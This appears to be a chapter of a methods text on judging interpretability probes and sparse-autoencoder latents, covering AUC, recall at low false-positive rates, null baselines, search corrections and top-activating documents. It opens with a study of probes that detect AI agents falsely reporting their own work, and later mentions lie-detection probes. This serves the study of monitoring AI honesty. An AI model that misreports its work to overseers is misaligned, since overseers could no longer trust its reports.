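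Recall can be much lower than the table suggests, because real scores need not follow bell curves. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect false claims in AI agents' reports of their own work. They ran transcripts from Google's Gemini models through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations. The probe had an AUC of 0.979. If its scores followed bell curves, its recall would be about 71% at a 1% false-positive rate. When they allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 transcripts with false claims, or 19%. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. An agent's run lasted 16 turns on average, so even the 1% limit could mean a false alarm in about 15% of honest transcripts, if the turns were independent.

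AUC and recall at a low false-positive rate can also rank probes differently. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam detectors on one to ten spam emails and either the same number of ordinary emails or 1,750. With more ordinary emails, their five best kinds of probe improved on both measures when tested on new emails. On text messages, the same probes gained 0.012 in AUC but lost 0.031 in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Someone monitoring a large volume of messages would probably care more about the drop in recall.

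### Why a sparse unit can have a low AUC

An SAE latent is zero on most texts, so many of the pairs that AUC compares are ties. Suppose a latent is active on 60% of positives and on no negatives. The positive has the higher value in 60% of pairs and the other 40% are tied, so the AUC is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.80. This looks mediocre, even though the latent activates only on positives.

For any unit that is either on or off, the formula is

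AUC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2

A unit that is active on every positive and on 40% of negatives also has an AUC of 0.80. But if one text in 1,000 is positive, only one in 400 of its activations is on a positive text. A search that keeps units with an AUC above 0.7 would keep this unit and discard a latent that is active on 35% of positives and no negatives. The French noun unit from the previous section, which is active on three in ten French tokens and on nothing in English, has an AUC of 0.65 on individual tokens.

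A score can detect which texts contain a concept even if its recall on tokens is low. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored the tokens of texts and images by how far their activations lay along a concept's direction. (The models they studied treat each patch of an image as a token.) In one collection of images, only about 40% of a concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept, even at the best layer.

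Most images with the concept had at least one token above that level. This is weak evidence by itself, since 87% of images without the concept would too if each had 100 independent tokens. The stronger evidence is that detecting concepts from the most extreme tokens alone worked better than using an average over all tokens. With one model, F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.83 on a collection of photographs and from 0.28 to 0.45 on texts labelled by emotion.

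Single latents can also have a high AUC when researchers select them by AUC. *AxBench* (2025) tests methods for detecting 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts come from descriptions of SAE latents, so each has a latent that supposedly detects it. Those latents had an average AUC of 0.695. Using the latent with the highest AUC on labelled training examples for each concept instead raised the average to 0.917, close to the 0.940 of a linear probe.

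But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. The texts were evidently easy to tell apart by their vocabulary, so the chosen latents' score of 0.917 is weak evidence that they track anything more abstract than words.

### Is the unit broader or narrower than the label?

AUC combines missed positives and false alarms into one number, so unlike precision and recall, it can't give a rough idea of a unit's breadth. The passive-verb neuron from the previous section had high recall and low precision. When Gurnee and colleagues searched the same model for verbs in general, they found a neuron with the opposite profile. It was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or on some plural main verbs and participles.

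As a detector of verbs, this neuron is flawed because it misses many of them. It might still be a good detector of a narrower category that is useful to the model but has no name in grammar.

Low precision alone doesn't show whether a unit tracks one broad category or several unrelated things. The neurons that respond to "social security" and many unrelated phrases had higher recall than precision, like the passive-verb neuron. A researcher has to read the false positives and see whether they have anything in common with the positives.

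Precision also depends on how many negatives the test contains. The paper-title neuron from the previous section had an F1 above 0.95. Since recall can't exceed 1, its precision in that test must have been at least 0.90. In ordinary text, its precision was below 0.5 because it also fired on section titles.

A high AUC doesn't rule out this problem either. In the previous section's example, with one paper-title token and two section-title tokens per 1,000, the neuron has a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, so its AUC is 0.999. Yet only a third of its activations are on paper titles, and "titles" would be a better name for it than "paper titles". Researchers can estimate recall from any representative sample of positives, but to estimate precision they need text in which negatives are as common and as varied as usual.

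### Which score answers which question?

| Score | Question | Needs a cut-off? | Depends on the share of positives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all texts does the classifier label correctly? | Yes | Yes |
| AUC | How often is a random positive above a random negative? | No | No |
| F1 | Does the unit find most positives without many false alarms? | Yes | Yes |
| Average precision | How pure is the ranking down to each positive? | No | Yes |
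| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | How many positives can it catch if few negatives may be flagged? | Set by the chosen rate | No |

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures for a rare concept. If one text in 1,000 is positive, a classifier that labels every text negative is 99.9% accurate, while the probe with an AUC of 0.99 and a 1% false-positive rate is only 99.0% accurate.

F1 ignores true negatives, so a classifier that always predicts "no" scores zero. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the cut-off. The obvious cut-off for SAE latents is zero, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026) counts any latent above it as active. *AxBench* instead uses the cut-off that gives the highest F1. Because most concepts are rare in real text, it also reports results on data with about 1% positives, where the methods rank in roughly the same order as on balanced data.

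Researchers disagree about whether average precision should replace AUC when positives are rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* argued for precision and recall in 2015, using simulated and biomedical data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that average precision compares classifiers better when positives are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim, 167 of them without giving a source.

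Their argument starts from a pair of formulas. For each positive, let t be its score, FPR(t) the share of negatives above t, and q(t) the share of all texts above t. Then

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

average precision = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of FPR(t) / q(t)

Both averages are over the positives. Few texts score above a high threshold t, so q(t) is small there, and average precision penalises false alarms near the top of the ranking more heavily than those further down, while AUC gives every false alarm the same weight.

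For example, suppose that a unit ranks four texts in the order other, French, other, French. Its AUC is 0.25 and its average precision is 0.50. Swapping either the top two texts or the bottom two raises AUC to 0.50. Average precision rises to 0.75 with the first swap but only to 0.58 with the second.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and average precision should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare positives are. They recommend AUC for comparing classifiers without a particular use in mind, or when missing a positive is a serious mistake, as in cancer screening. They recommend average precision when false alarms are a serious problem and only the top of the list will be used, as in choosing molecules for expensive drug tests. They also warn that average precision can favour groups in which positives are more common. *The receiver operating characteristic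 curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) also defends the ROC curve and argues that its critics misinterpret how it differs from precision and recall.

For language models, this suggests using AUC to test whether a layer separates two classes at all. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUC for this reason to study how models represent lies, and notes that a working lie detector would need a strict limit on false alarms. But someone naming a unit usually wants to know what its strongest activations have in common. Average precision and precision on ordinary text come closer to answering that, though *Resolving power* (2023) cautions that precision-recall curves are imprecise when examples are few and positives are rare.

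A ranking can have a fairly high AUC even if its top token is irrelevant. Torrielli and colleagues examined ten combinations of dataset and model in which relevant tokens were rare. In seven of them, the best single signal did not rank a relevant token first in any transcript. The top token was often one, such as the first in the transcript, where a few coordinates of the activation are huge regardless of the text. In three of these seven, adding another signal to the ranking made the top token relevant in 59% to 77% of transcripts. AUC improved much less, because one token among thousands hardly affects it.

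## How high can a probe score without any learned concept?

A probe can score far above chance without detecting anything the model has learned. A flexible probe may memorise labels, the words of a text may be enough to predict the label before any layer processes them, and a search through thousands of units will find some that fit the labels by luck. Researchers check for this by removing one possible source of the score at a time and measuring how well a probe does without it, which gives a range of scores called a null.

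| Baseline | What the researcher changes | What a large gap rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Gives each text the label of another text | Label frequencies alone explain the score | Any real difference between the classes, including wording |
| Control task | Gives every occurrence of a word the same random label | The probe could do as well by memorising words | Whether training put the information there |
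| Untrained network | Replaces the model's weights with random ones | The architecture and the input are enough | Whether the score tracks the concept or a correlated cue |
| Word vectors | Averages the vectors of the words and skips the layers | The words are enough, whatever their order | What the layers add |
| Random directions | Replaces the probe's weights with random ones | Almost any direction separates the texts | Whether the direction tracks the concept or another difference |

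### Shuffled labels

When Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the labels of their training texts, their probes' accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer of all seven models. It fell just as far when they fed the models random tokens. They conclude that the probes don't learn the concepts on their own. But a probe trained on meaningless labels learns nothing that applies to new texts, so it would score about 50% even if it could learn the concept from raw text. The drop does show that the real labels are related to the activations, but a difference in wording between texts with different labels would be enough to produce that relationship.

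Shuffled labels are more useful for finding the right chance level. One task in *Refit the Probe* (2026) involves the six ways of ordering three objects, so random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached 17.5% to 17.9%, because some answers are more common at some positions in a sequence. Probes trained on the real labels reached at least 93.8%.

Researchers can also shuffle labels within groups, so that a known confound still predicts the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. Shuffling the labels only among activations at the same position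 preserves this relationship between position and success. Probes with the real labels still beat those with shuffled labels by an average AUC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang used labels that are arbitrary but consistent, so that memorising them pays off. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. If "dog" gets the tag for verbs, it keeps that tag wherever it appears. A probe can then do well on new sentences only by recognising each word and recalling its tag, and it has to guess the tags of words that were not in the training data. The selectivity of a probe is

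selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, three probes had almost the same accuracy on the real tags but very different selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

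The larger network could have memorised a tag for most words, but the control task doesn't show that it memorised the real tags. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, one can't tell whether it did.

Selectivity depends on the layer as well as the probe. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, which helps with both the linguistic task and the control task.

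*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe reached 74.48% on a control task, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone.

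A single-unit probe can hardly memorise anything, so the search for the unit is a much bigger source of spurious success.

### Word vectors and untrained networks

A model's embedding layer gives each token a fixed vector, whatever the context. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that the last token's vector was useless for detecting ambition, as expected, since the last token is often a full stop. But the average of these vectors over a whole text gave an accuracy of 87%, compared with 92% for the last token's activation in the final layer of Llama-3-8B. So most of the probe's accuracy on these short texts can be achieved just from knowing which words they contain.

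They then ran their probes on stories of 32 sentences, only two of which involved the concept. The scores of probes on the last token's activation rose and fell at the right places, while those of probes on the running average did not. They take this as evidence that the layers do more than add up words. However, an average over the whole story so far necessarily dilutes the two relevant sentences, so an average over only the latest sentence would have been a fairer comparison.

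An untrained network is a stronger baseline than word vectors alone, since it also mixes information between positions. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through a version of the network with random weights. A linear probe on the output predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as on ELMo's trained second layer. This similarity doesn't show that the second layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech, because the probe's selectivity was lower on the untrained network, at 20.6. The probe could therefore rely on word identity much more there than on the trained layer.

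These word vectors came from a trained model, so the "untrained" network still contained some learned information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) randomises all of BERT, and a simple probe on the randomised network still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network, and lists variants for narrower questions, such as randising only some of the layers or using a partly trained model.

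SAEs run into the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of several Pythia models:

- the ordinary trained model
- a version with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a version that kept the trained word vectors but randomised the rest
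- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so that a word had no consistent vector at all

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had a language model describe them, and measured how well the descriptions predicted where each latent was active. In the larger models, the randomised versions scored close to the trained one, except for the version with noise as input, which was near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions did noticeably worse.

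Heap and colleagues think that random layers preserve or even sharpen structure already present in language, and they found some support for both possibilities in toy models. A random layer still turns the same word into similar vectors, so an SAE can learn an easily described latent for that word. They found that latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few different tokens, while in the trained model, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The usual score does not capture this difference.

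Heap and colleagues' result means that a latent can be easy to interpret without reflecting anything the model learned, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. For example, an SAE of an untrained transformer might have a latent for the word "le", and its maximum activation over a long text would detect French very well. One could check this by running the same search on an SAE of a randomised model and comparing its best AUC with the trained model's.

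### Does a layer contain information that the text lacks?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole attempt to separate what a layer encodes from what a probe learns. Call the label T, the text S and the activations R, and let I be mutual information. Since the layers can't add information about the text, the activations can't tell us more about the label than the text does:

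I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two texts produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the text from them. They then can't tell us less either:

I(T; R) = I(T; S)

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two texts share the same activations, which seemed safe because there are so many possible vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues have since proved this for standard transformers that predict the next token, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). With random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts give the same final activation at the last token with probability zero. They also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

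The proof doesn't depend on training, so an untrained transformer contains exactly as much information as a trained one about whether a text is French, sarcastic, or false. Measuring how much information a layer contains therefore doesn't show what a model has learned.

Pimentel and colleagues suggest measuring a gain over a simpler representation c(R), such as a vector for each word that ignores the context:

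gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

They estimated this for parts of speech in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag is 3.61 bits. An arbitrary vector for each word reduces it to 0.64 bits, and vectors from fastText, which learns one vector per word, reduce it to 0.39 bits. BERT's activations reduce it to 0.23 bits. So knowing the word alone removes more than 80% of the uncertainty, and BERT improves on fastText by only 0.16 bits.

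BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Basque, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.29, even though BERT can't do worse in theory, since its activations determine the word. The information was there, but the probe couldn't extract it from the available data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a proper measure of how easy information is to extract.

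### Measuring the effort of extraction

Voita and Titov proposed such a measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. If the labels are easy to predict from the activations, the message can be short.

In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Nobody has a trained probe at the start, so the first block of t₁ labels costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on:

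length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label)

The sum covers all later labels, and p is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct label. A confident, correct prediction adds almost nothing to the sum.

For example, take 1,000 yes-or-no labels and two layers. On both layers, a probe trained on 500 labels needs 0.1 bits for each new label. On the first layer, a probe trained on only 100 labels also needs just 0.1 bits per label, so the message takes 100 + 900 × 0.1 = 190 bits. On the second layer, the probe needs 0.9 bits per label until it has seen 500, so the message takes 100 + 400 × 0.9 + 500 × 0.1 = 510 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the concept is much easier to learn from the first layer.

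Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo with the control task and with random weights above the word vectors:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Code length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Real tags / control task, word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| Real tags / control task, first layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Trained / random first layer, parts of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 192 / 294 |
| Trained / random first layer, types of phrase | 86.4% / 77.6% | 570 / 1,081 |

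On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet sending the random tags took a much longer message. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the message was always shorter for the real ones. A second method, which counts the cost of sending the probe's weights, gave similar results. It also removed unneeded neurons from the probe's two hidden layers. On the word vectors, this left 33 and 49 neurons for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

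Measuring code length is a good answer to Pimentel and colleagues, because two layers with the same information can have very different code lengths. But the length still depends on the kind of probe, and a correlated cue that is easy to read also gives a short code.

### When random directions score 0.9

The baselines so far don't test whether the probe's direction is special. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tested this and found that a high AUC meant very little.

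Some fact-checking systems first have a language model split a passage into separate claims. Yen measured how often the model replaces information in the passage with what it learned in training. He altered a year in each of 176 biographies of well-known people and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct split them into claims. When he invited the model to correct mistakes, 4.3% of the claims contradicted the passage in this way, compared with 0.2% under neutral instructions.

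Researchers had already studied similar conflicts in question answering. If the same mechanism underlies both, a probe trained on one should detect the other. Yen trained a linear probe on 852 activations from NQ-Swap, a dataset whose passages give a wrong answer in place of the correct one. He then applied it, without further training, to the claims from the biographies.

At layer 28, the last layer, the probe distinguished conflicting claims from faithful ones with an AUC of 0.94. The AUC was 0.98 in a stricter comparison, with matched text and instructions, between 108 claims that restored the original year and 62 that copied the altered one.

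Then he scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions. On the matched contrast at layer 28, the middle 95% of their AUCs ran from 0.09 to 0.91. If the scores had been unrelated to the two groups, the range would have been about 0.41 to 0.59.

Yen thinks random directions probably do so well because a few directions have large variance, but did not test this. For example, suppose one coordinate of the activation varies by hundreds between claims while the others vary by about one, and it is usually higher when the model restores the year. The score along a random direction is then mostly that coordinate times a random weight, so the AUC is near 1 if the weight is positive and near 0 if it is negative.

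More claims of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because a random direction would still separate them. The probe's AUC hardly changed when Yen had the model generate the claims again five times, but a random direction would also give stable results. In a test that shuffled the claims' labels, the probe's best AUC was highly significant (p = 0.0005), but this shows only that the two groups differ along the probe's direction. They may differ along most other directions as well.

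Yen tested 21 layers, so he also corrected for the number of tests, using 2,000 new random directions drawn in each of three ways:

| How Yen drew the random directions | Layers where the probe stood out | Corrected p at layer 28 (conflicting against faithful / matched) |
|---|---|---|
| All directions equally likely | 28 only | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Following the variation in the NQ-Swap activations | 28 only | 0.03 / 0.01 |
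| Following the variation in the claims' activations | None | 0.19 / 0.15 |

The evidence for even this one layer is fragile, because it isn't clear which way of drawing directions is right. Yen had decided beforehand that the probe should beat the nulls in at least half the layers, and it fell far short of that.

The comparisons were easy. Probes trained on the claims themselves reached AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00 at every layer, even when they only had to tell which version of the biographies a claim came from. A separate model that compared each claim with the passage, without using any activations, reached 0.998 on the matched contrast.

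When Yen compared recalled details with copied ones in biographies without an altered year, the AUC at layer 28 was only 0.665. This suggests that the probe detects more than the difference between recalling and copying, though the recalled and copied claims also differed in content. The study covers one model and one kind of error, so it doesn't show that random directions generally score highly. But testing random directions takes only a few hours on an ordinary processor, and without that test, a high AUC on a small, uniform set of texts is hard to interpret.

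### Searching through many units

Searching for the best unit can also produce a high score by chance. Suppose there are 10 French texts and 10 others, and a unit gives each text a different, meaningless value. Of the 184,756 ways to assign 10 of the 20 ranks to the French texts, only one puts them all at the top, so the unit has a 1 in 184,756 chance of separating the texts perfectly.

An SAE with 131,072 latents gives the researcher that many chances. If all the values were meaningless, the expected number of perfect units would be 131,072 / 184,756, or about 0.7. Counting units that put all the French texts at the bottom doubles this to 1.4. (Real latents are zero on many texts, and the resulting ties make perfect separation by luck less likely.)

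With more texts, a perfect score by luck soon becomes practically impossible, but the best AUC can remain well above 0.5. This is roughly the AUC that one meaningless unit in 131,072 would reach:

| Texts in each class | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 |

With 50 texts per class, the best of 131,072 units would reach an AUC of about 0.75 by chance, so that score would be strong evidence only if the unit had been chosen in advance.

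The simplest remedy is to test the chosen unit on new texts, where a meaningless unit will have an AUC of around 0.5 however many units the researcher searched. This works only if she tests one unit or corrects for testing a few. If she tests the top 100 units on the new texts and reports the best, its score may again be high by chance. New texts from the same source also don't protect against a cue that both sets of texts share.

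Researchers who can't set aside any texts can correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of units, so each of the 131,072 units needs a p-value below 0.00000038. With 10 texts per class, even a perfect unit has a p-value of 1/184,756, or 0.0000054, so no unit could pass. A perfect unit needs at least 12 texts per class to pass. Holm's method, which Yen used, is slightly less strict because it reduces the penalty after each unit that passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the units that pass, which suits a researcher who wants a list of candidates to examine further.

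*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately left out the correction when testing the randomised BERT, and found that several of the main directions of variation were "significantly" correlated with the sentiment of 300 review sentences at the 0.05 level. The paper describes these correlations as unlikely to survive a correction.

Corrections of this kind can be too strict when many units carry similar information, since 1,000 near-copies of a unit don't provide 1,000 separate chances. A permutation test avoids this. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the entire search, and records the AUC of the best unit. After B shuffles,

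p = (1 + number of shuffles with a best AUC at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

A shuffled-label test must repeat the whole search for each shuffle, not just retest the winner. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated health-sensor data with no signal and chose the best of eight analysis methods each time. When the labels were shuffled only after the method was chosen, the test gave a false positive in 24% of simulations instead of the intended 5%. When Alve repeated the choice for every shuffle, the rate was 4%. These figures are rough because they come from at most 30 simulations, but a search over the units in a language model has far more than eight options.

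The same applies to every other step that uses the labels. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to test whether models had seen benchmark questions in training. On simulated data with no effect, resampling the questions without retraining the probe gave up to 9% false positives, and retraining it on shuffled labels gave 2%. On real models, Braun subtracted an estimate of how well the texts could be told apart for other reasons. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate raised one result's p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

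### Leakage between training and test texts

A held-out test fails if the test texts are too similar to the training texts. In NQ-Swap, each question appears twice, once with a conflict and once without. When Yen split the data at random, one version often went into the training set and the other into the test set. The probe at layer 8 then had a test accuracy of 24%, far worse than guessing. It had memorised the label of the training version and gave the same label to the near-copy, which had the opposite label. When Yen kept both versions in the same set, accuracy rose to 56%.

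Leakage between the training and test sets usually inflates probe accuracy, because similar texts usually have the same label. If extracts from one French novel end up in both sets, a probe can use the characters' names to score well without detecting French. The remedy is to keep texts that share a novel, author or pair in the same set.

Significance tests must also account for which novel each extract came from, because 1,000 extracts from 20 novels are not 1,000 independent texts. In Alve's simulations, where each person contributed between 8 and 30 recordings, treating every recording as independent gave false positives 70% to 80% of the time, and adding more people didn't help. For a property of the whole novel, such as its author's nationality, the researcher should compute one score per novel and shuffle the labels of whole novels.

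## What do a unit's top-activating documents show?

Even if a unit separates French texts from other texts, does so again on new texts, and beats the baselines in the previous section, researchers still have to decide what it responds to. They usually do this by reading the documents that activate it most.

A researcher finds a unit's top-activating documents by running the model on a large collection of text and recording the unit's value at every token. She scores each passage by the unit's highest value in it and keeps the top 10 or 20. For example, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (*Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, 2026) searched 10 million tokens in overlapping windows of 64 tokens. Websites such as Neuroscope and Neuronpedia display top passages for many units in open models. They usually shade each token by its activation,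 so readers can see where the unit's value was highest.

This method needs no labels, so it can reveal properties that nobody thought to label. For example, it revealed that section titles also activated the paper-title neuron. But a person who sees a pattern in 20 passages can be wrong about the unit in several ways.

### Why the top of the range can mislead

Top-activating documents are a tiny and unusual share of the texts that activate a unit. A unit that is active on 1% of tokens activates 3 million times in 300 million tokens, so the top 20 activations are one in every 150,000.

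Twenty activations picked at random would be much better evidence. If all 20 fit a description, the researcher could be fairly confident that at least 86% of all activations fit it, because if more than 14% didn't, a random sample of 20 would include an exception more than 95% of the time. The researcher can't draw the same conclusion from the top 20, even if they all fit.

In their search for neurons that respond to compound words, Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model responds to "factors" in "prime factors". It was among the neurons that looked almost perfect when tested against other phrases with "prime" or "factors". But in 300 million tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training data, it also responded to many unrelated phrases, such as "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant").

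They then looked at 10 billion tokens from another part of the Pile. In 16 of the top 20 passages, the neuron was active on the "he" of German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who read only those passages would probably call it a neuron for a German word.

More text made the top passages less representative here. Suppose a unit has the value 8 on a word that occurs 50 times in 10 billion tokens, and values between 1 and 5 on other phrases that together occur a million times. The rare word fills the top 20, although it accounts for only one activation in 20,000. In 300 million tokens, the word would occur only once or twice, so the other phrases would fill nearly all of the top 20.

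A labelled dataset can also miss some of what a unit responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to the names of athletes in a particular sport. The dataset consisted of people's names, so it couldn't distinguish a neuron for basketball players from one for basketball in general. To check, they calculated each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest averages related to the sport in general, not just to its athletes. The exception was the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to anything Canadian.

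Per-token averages are more robust than top passages because they use all of a unit's activations. But a token that occurs only once or twice can still have an extreme average by chance, so Kantamneni and colleagues excluded tokens with fewer than ten occurrences in a similar analysis. Averages also ignore context. The Go neuron from an earlier section is active on "return" only in Go code, so its average on "return" depends mostly on how much of the corpus is Go.

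### Would a random direction have a pattern too?

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews the best-known warning about interpreting a unit from its top-activating documents, published by Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2021. They computed BERT's final-layer vectors for sentences from four corpora and asked annotators what the top sentences for each coordinate had in common. For one coordinate, the top sentences were about song lyrics in a corpus of trivia questions, historical events in Wikipedia, and taking objects out of containers in a corpus of books. Each description was convincing, but they can't all be what the coordinate encodes. On average, annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four corpora.

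Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for 25 of BERT's coordinates, and in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions. They found one in only 14% of 29 sets of sentences chosen at random, so the top sentences really did have something in common. But they had as much in common for a random direction as for one of BERT's own coordinates.

Each sentence can be thought of as a point in space, with similar sentences close together. The top sentences for any direction are the points furthest out in that direction. These are often neighbours, so they are similar to each other whatever the direction. A different corpus has its clusters in different places, so a different cluster may be furthest out in the same direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues give roughly this explanation, and add that annotators also have some tendency to find patterns.

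The experiment is weaker evidence against neurons and SAE latents than it may seem, because the coordinates of a layer's output, unlike neurons, were never likely to be individually meaningful. But it shows that a convincing pattern is weak evidence that a unit is special. Heap and colleagues' finding that latents from randomised networks can also be easy to describe supports the same conclusion. To check whether a unit is special, a researcher can mix in sets of top passages for random directions and describe every set without knowing which is which.

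A direction's top passages can also fail to reveal a concept it carries. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested this with 334 known concepts from *AxBench*, using the difference of class means as the direction for each. They showed a language model the eight passages from a 10-million-token corpus that best matched each direction and asked it to choose the concept from ten options. The model was right 61% of the time, compared with 99% when it saw eight new texts about the concept. Perhaps many of the concepts were too rare in the corpus, so the top passages matched the direction for some other reason.

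### How a model writes and tests a description

Reading 20 passages for each of 100,000 latents is impractical for people, so researchers usually have a language model do it. This model, called the explainer, receives passages with the activations marked and writes a short description, such as "legal clauses". A second model, the scorer, then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other text.

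*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces this approach to 2023 work by Steven Bills and co-workers, who had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To test each description, they had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For example, if the real values on five tokens are 0, 0, 4, 0 and 2 and the predictions are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, the correlation is 0.92. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

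A low score could mean that the description is wrong, that the neuron responds to too many things for any short description to work, or that the scorer is bad at predicting numbers. A high score is also ambiguous, and Feldhus and Kopf note that it could come from the scorer's own skill at finding patterns.

Researchers have since added simpler tests. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four:

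| Score | What the scorer does with the description | How well it did |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on each token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Decides whether the unit is active in a passage | AUC, for top passages against random ones |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the right ones | AUC over tokens |
| Purity | Rates how well each passage fits the description | Average precision when the unit's activation ranks the passages |

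A description that is too broad can easily score well on detection. "French text" would score well for the French noun unit from earlier sections, because all the unit's top passages are in French and few random passages are. Only French passages without nouns could reveal the mistake, and random sampling will hardly ever produce one. Fuzzing could catch the mistake, because the scorer would have to accept nouns and reject other French words.

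### When the AUC and the description disagree

Kantamneni and colleagues had both an AUC and a description for many latents, because they asked GPT-4o to describe the best single latent for each of their datasets. Some of the results were:

| What the dataset asks | AUC of the best latent | GPT-4o's description (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the athlete play basketball? | 0.943 | Basketball teams, players and terms |
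| Is the news fake? | 0.968 | Conspiracy theories and secretive organizations |
| Is the place in Italy? | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Is the headline from Obama's presidency? | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |
| Did ChatGPT write the text? | 0.816 | Statistical or numerical data |
| Does the text contain "living room"? | 0.999 | Rooms in a house, particularly living rooms |
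| Is the news story about a given topic? (three topics) | 0.988 to 0.991 | Mathematical or programming notation |

The basketball latent's description fits the dataset. The fake news latent's description also makes sense, but it suggests that the latent detects a common subject of fake news rather than whether a story is true.

The description of the Italy latent is probably wrong. A latent for researchers' names would be unlikely to rank an Italian place above a non-Italian one in 99% of pairs, and Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the latent responds to Italian concepts. Perhaps its top passages were lists of authors with Italian surnames, and GPT-4o described them only as researchers' names. If so, the latent might respond to the spelling of Italian names rather than to Italy itself. One could test this with English sentences about Italian politics that contain no Italian names,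 and with Italian surnames in stories set in New York.

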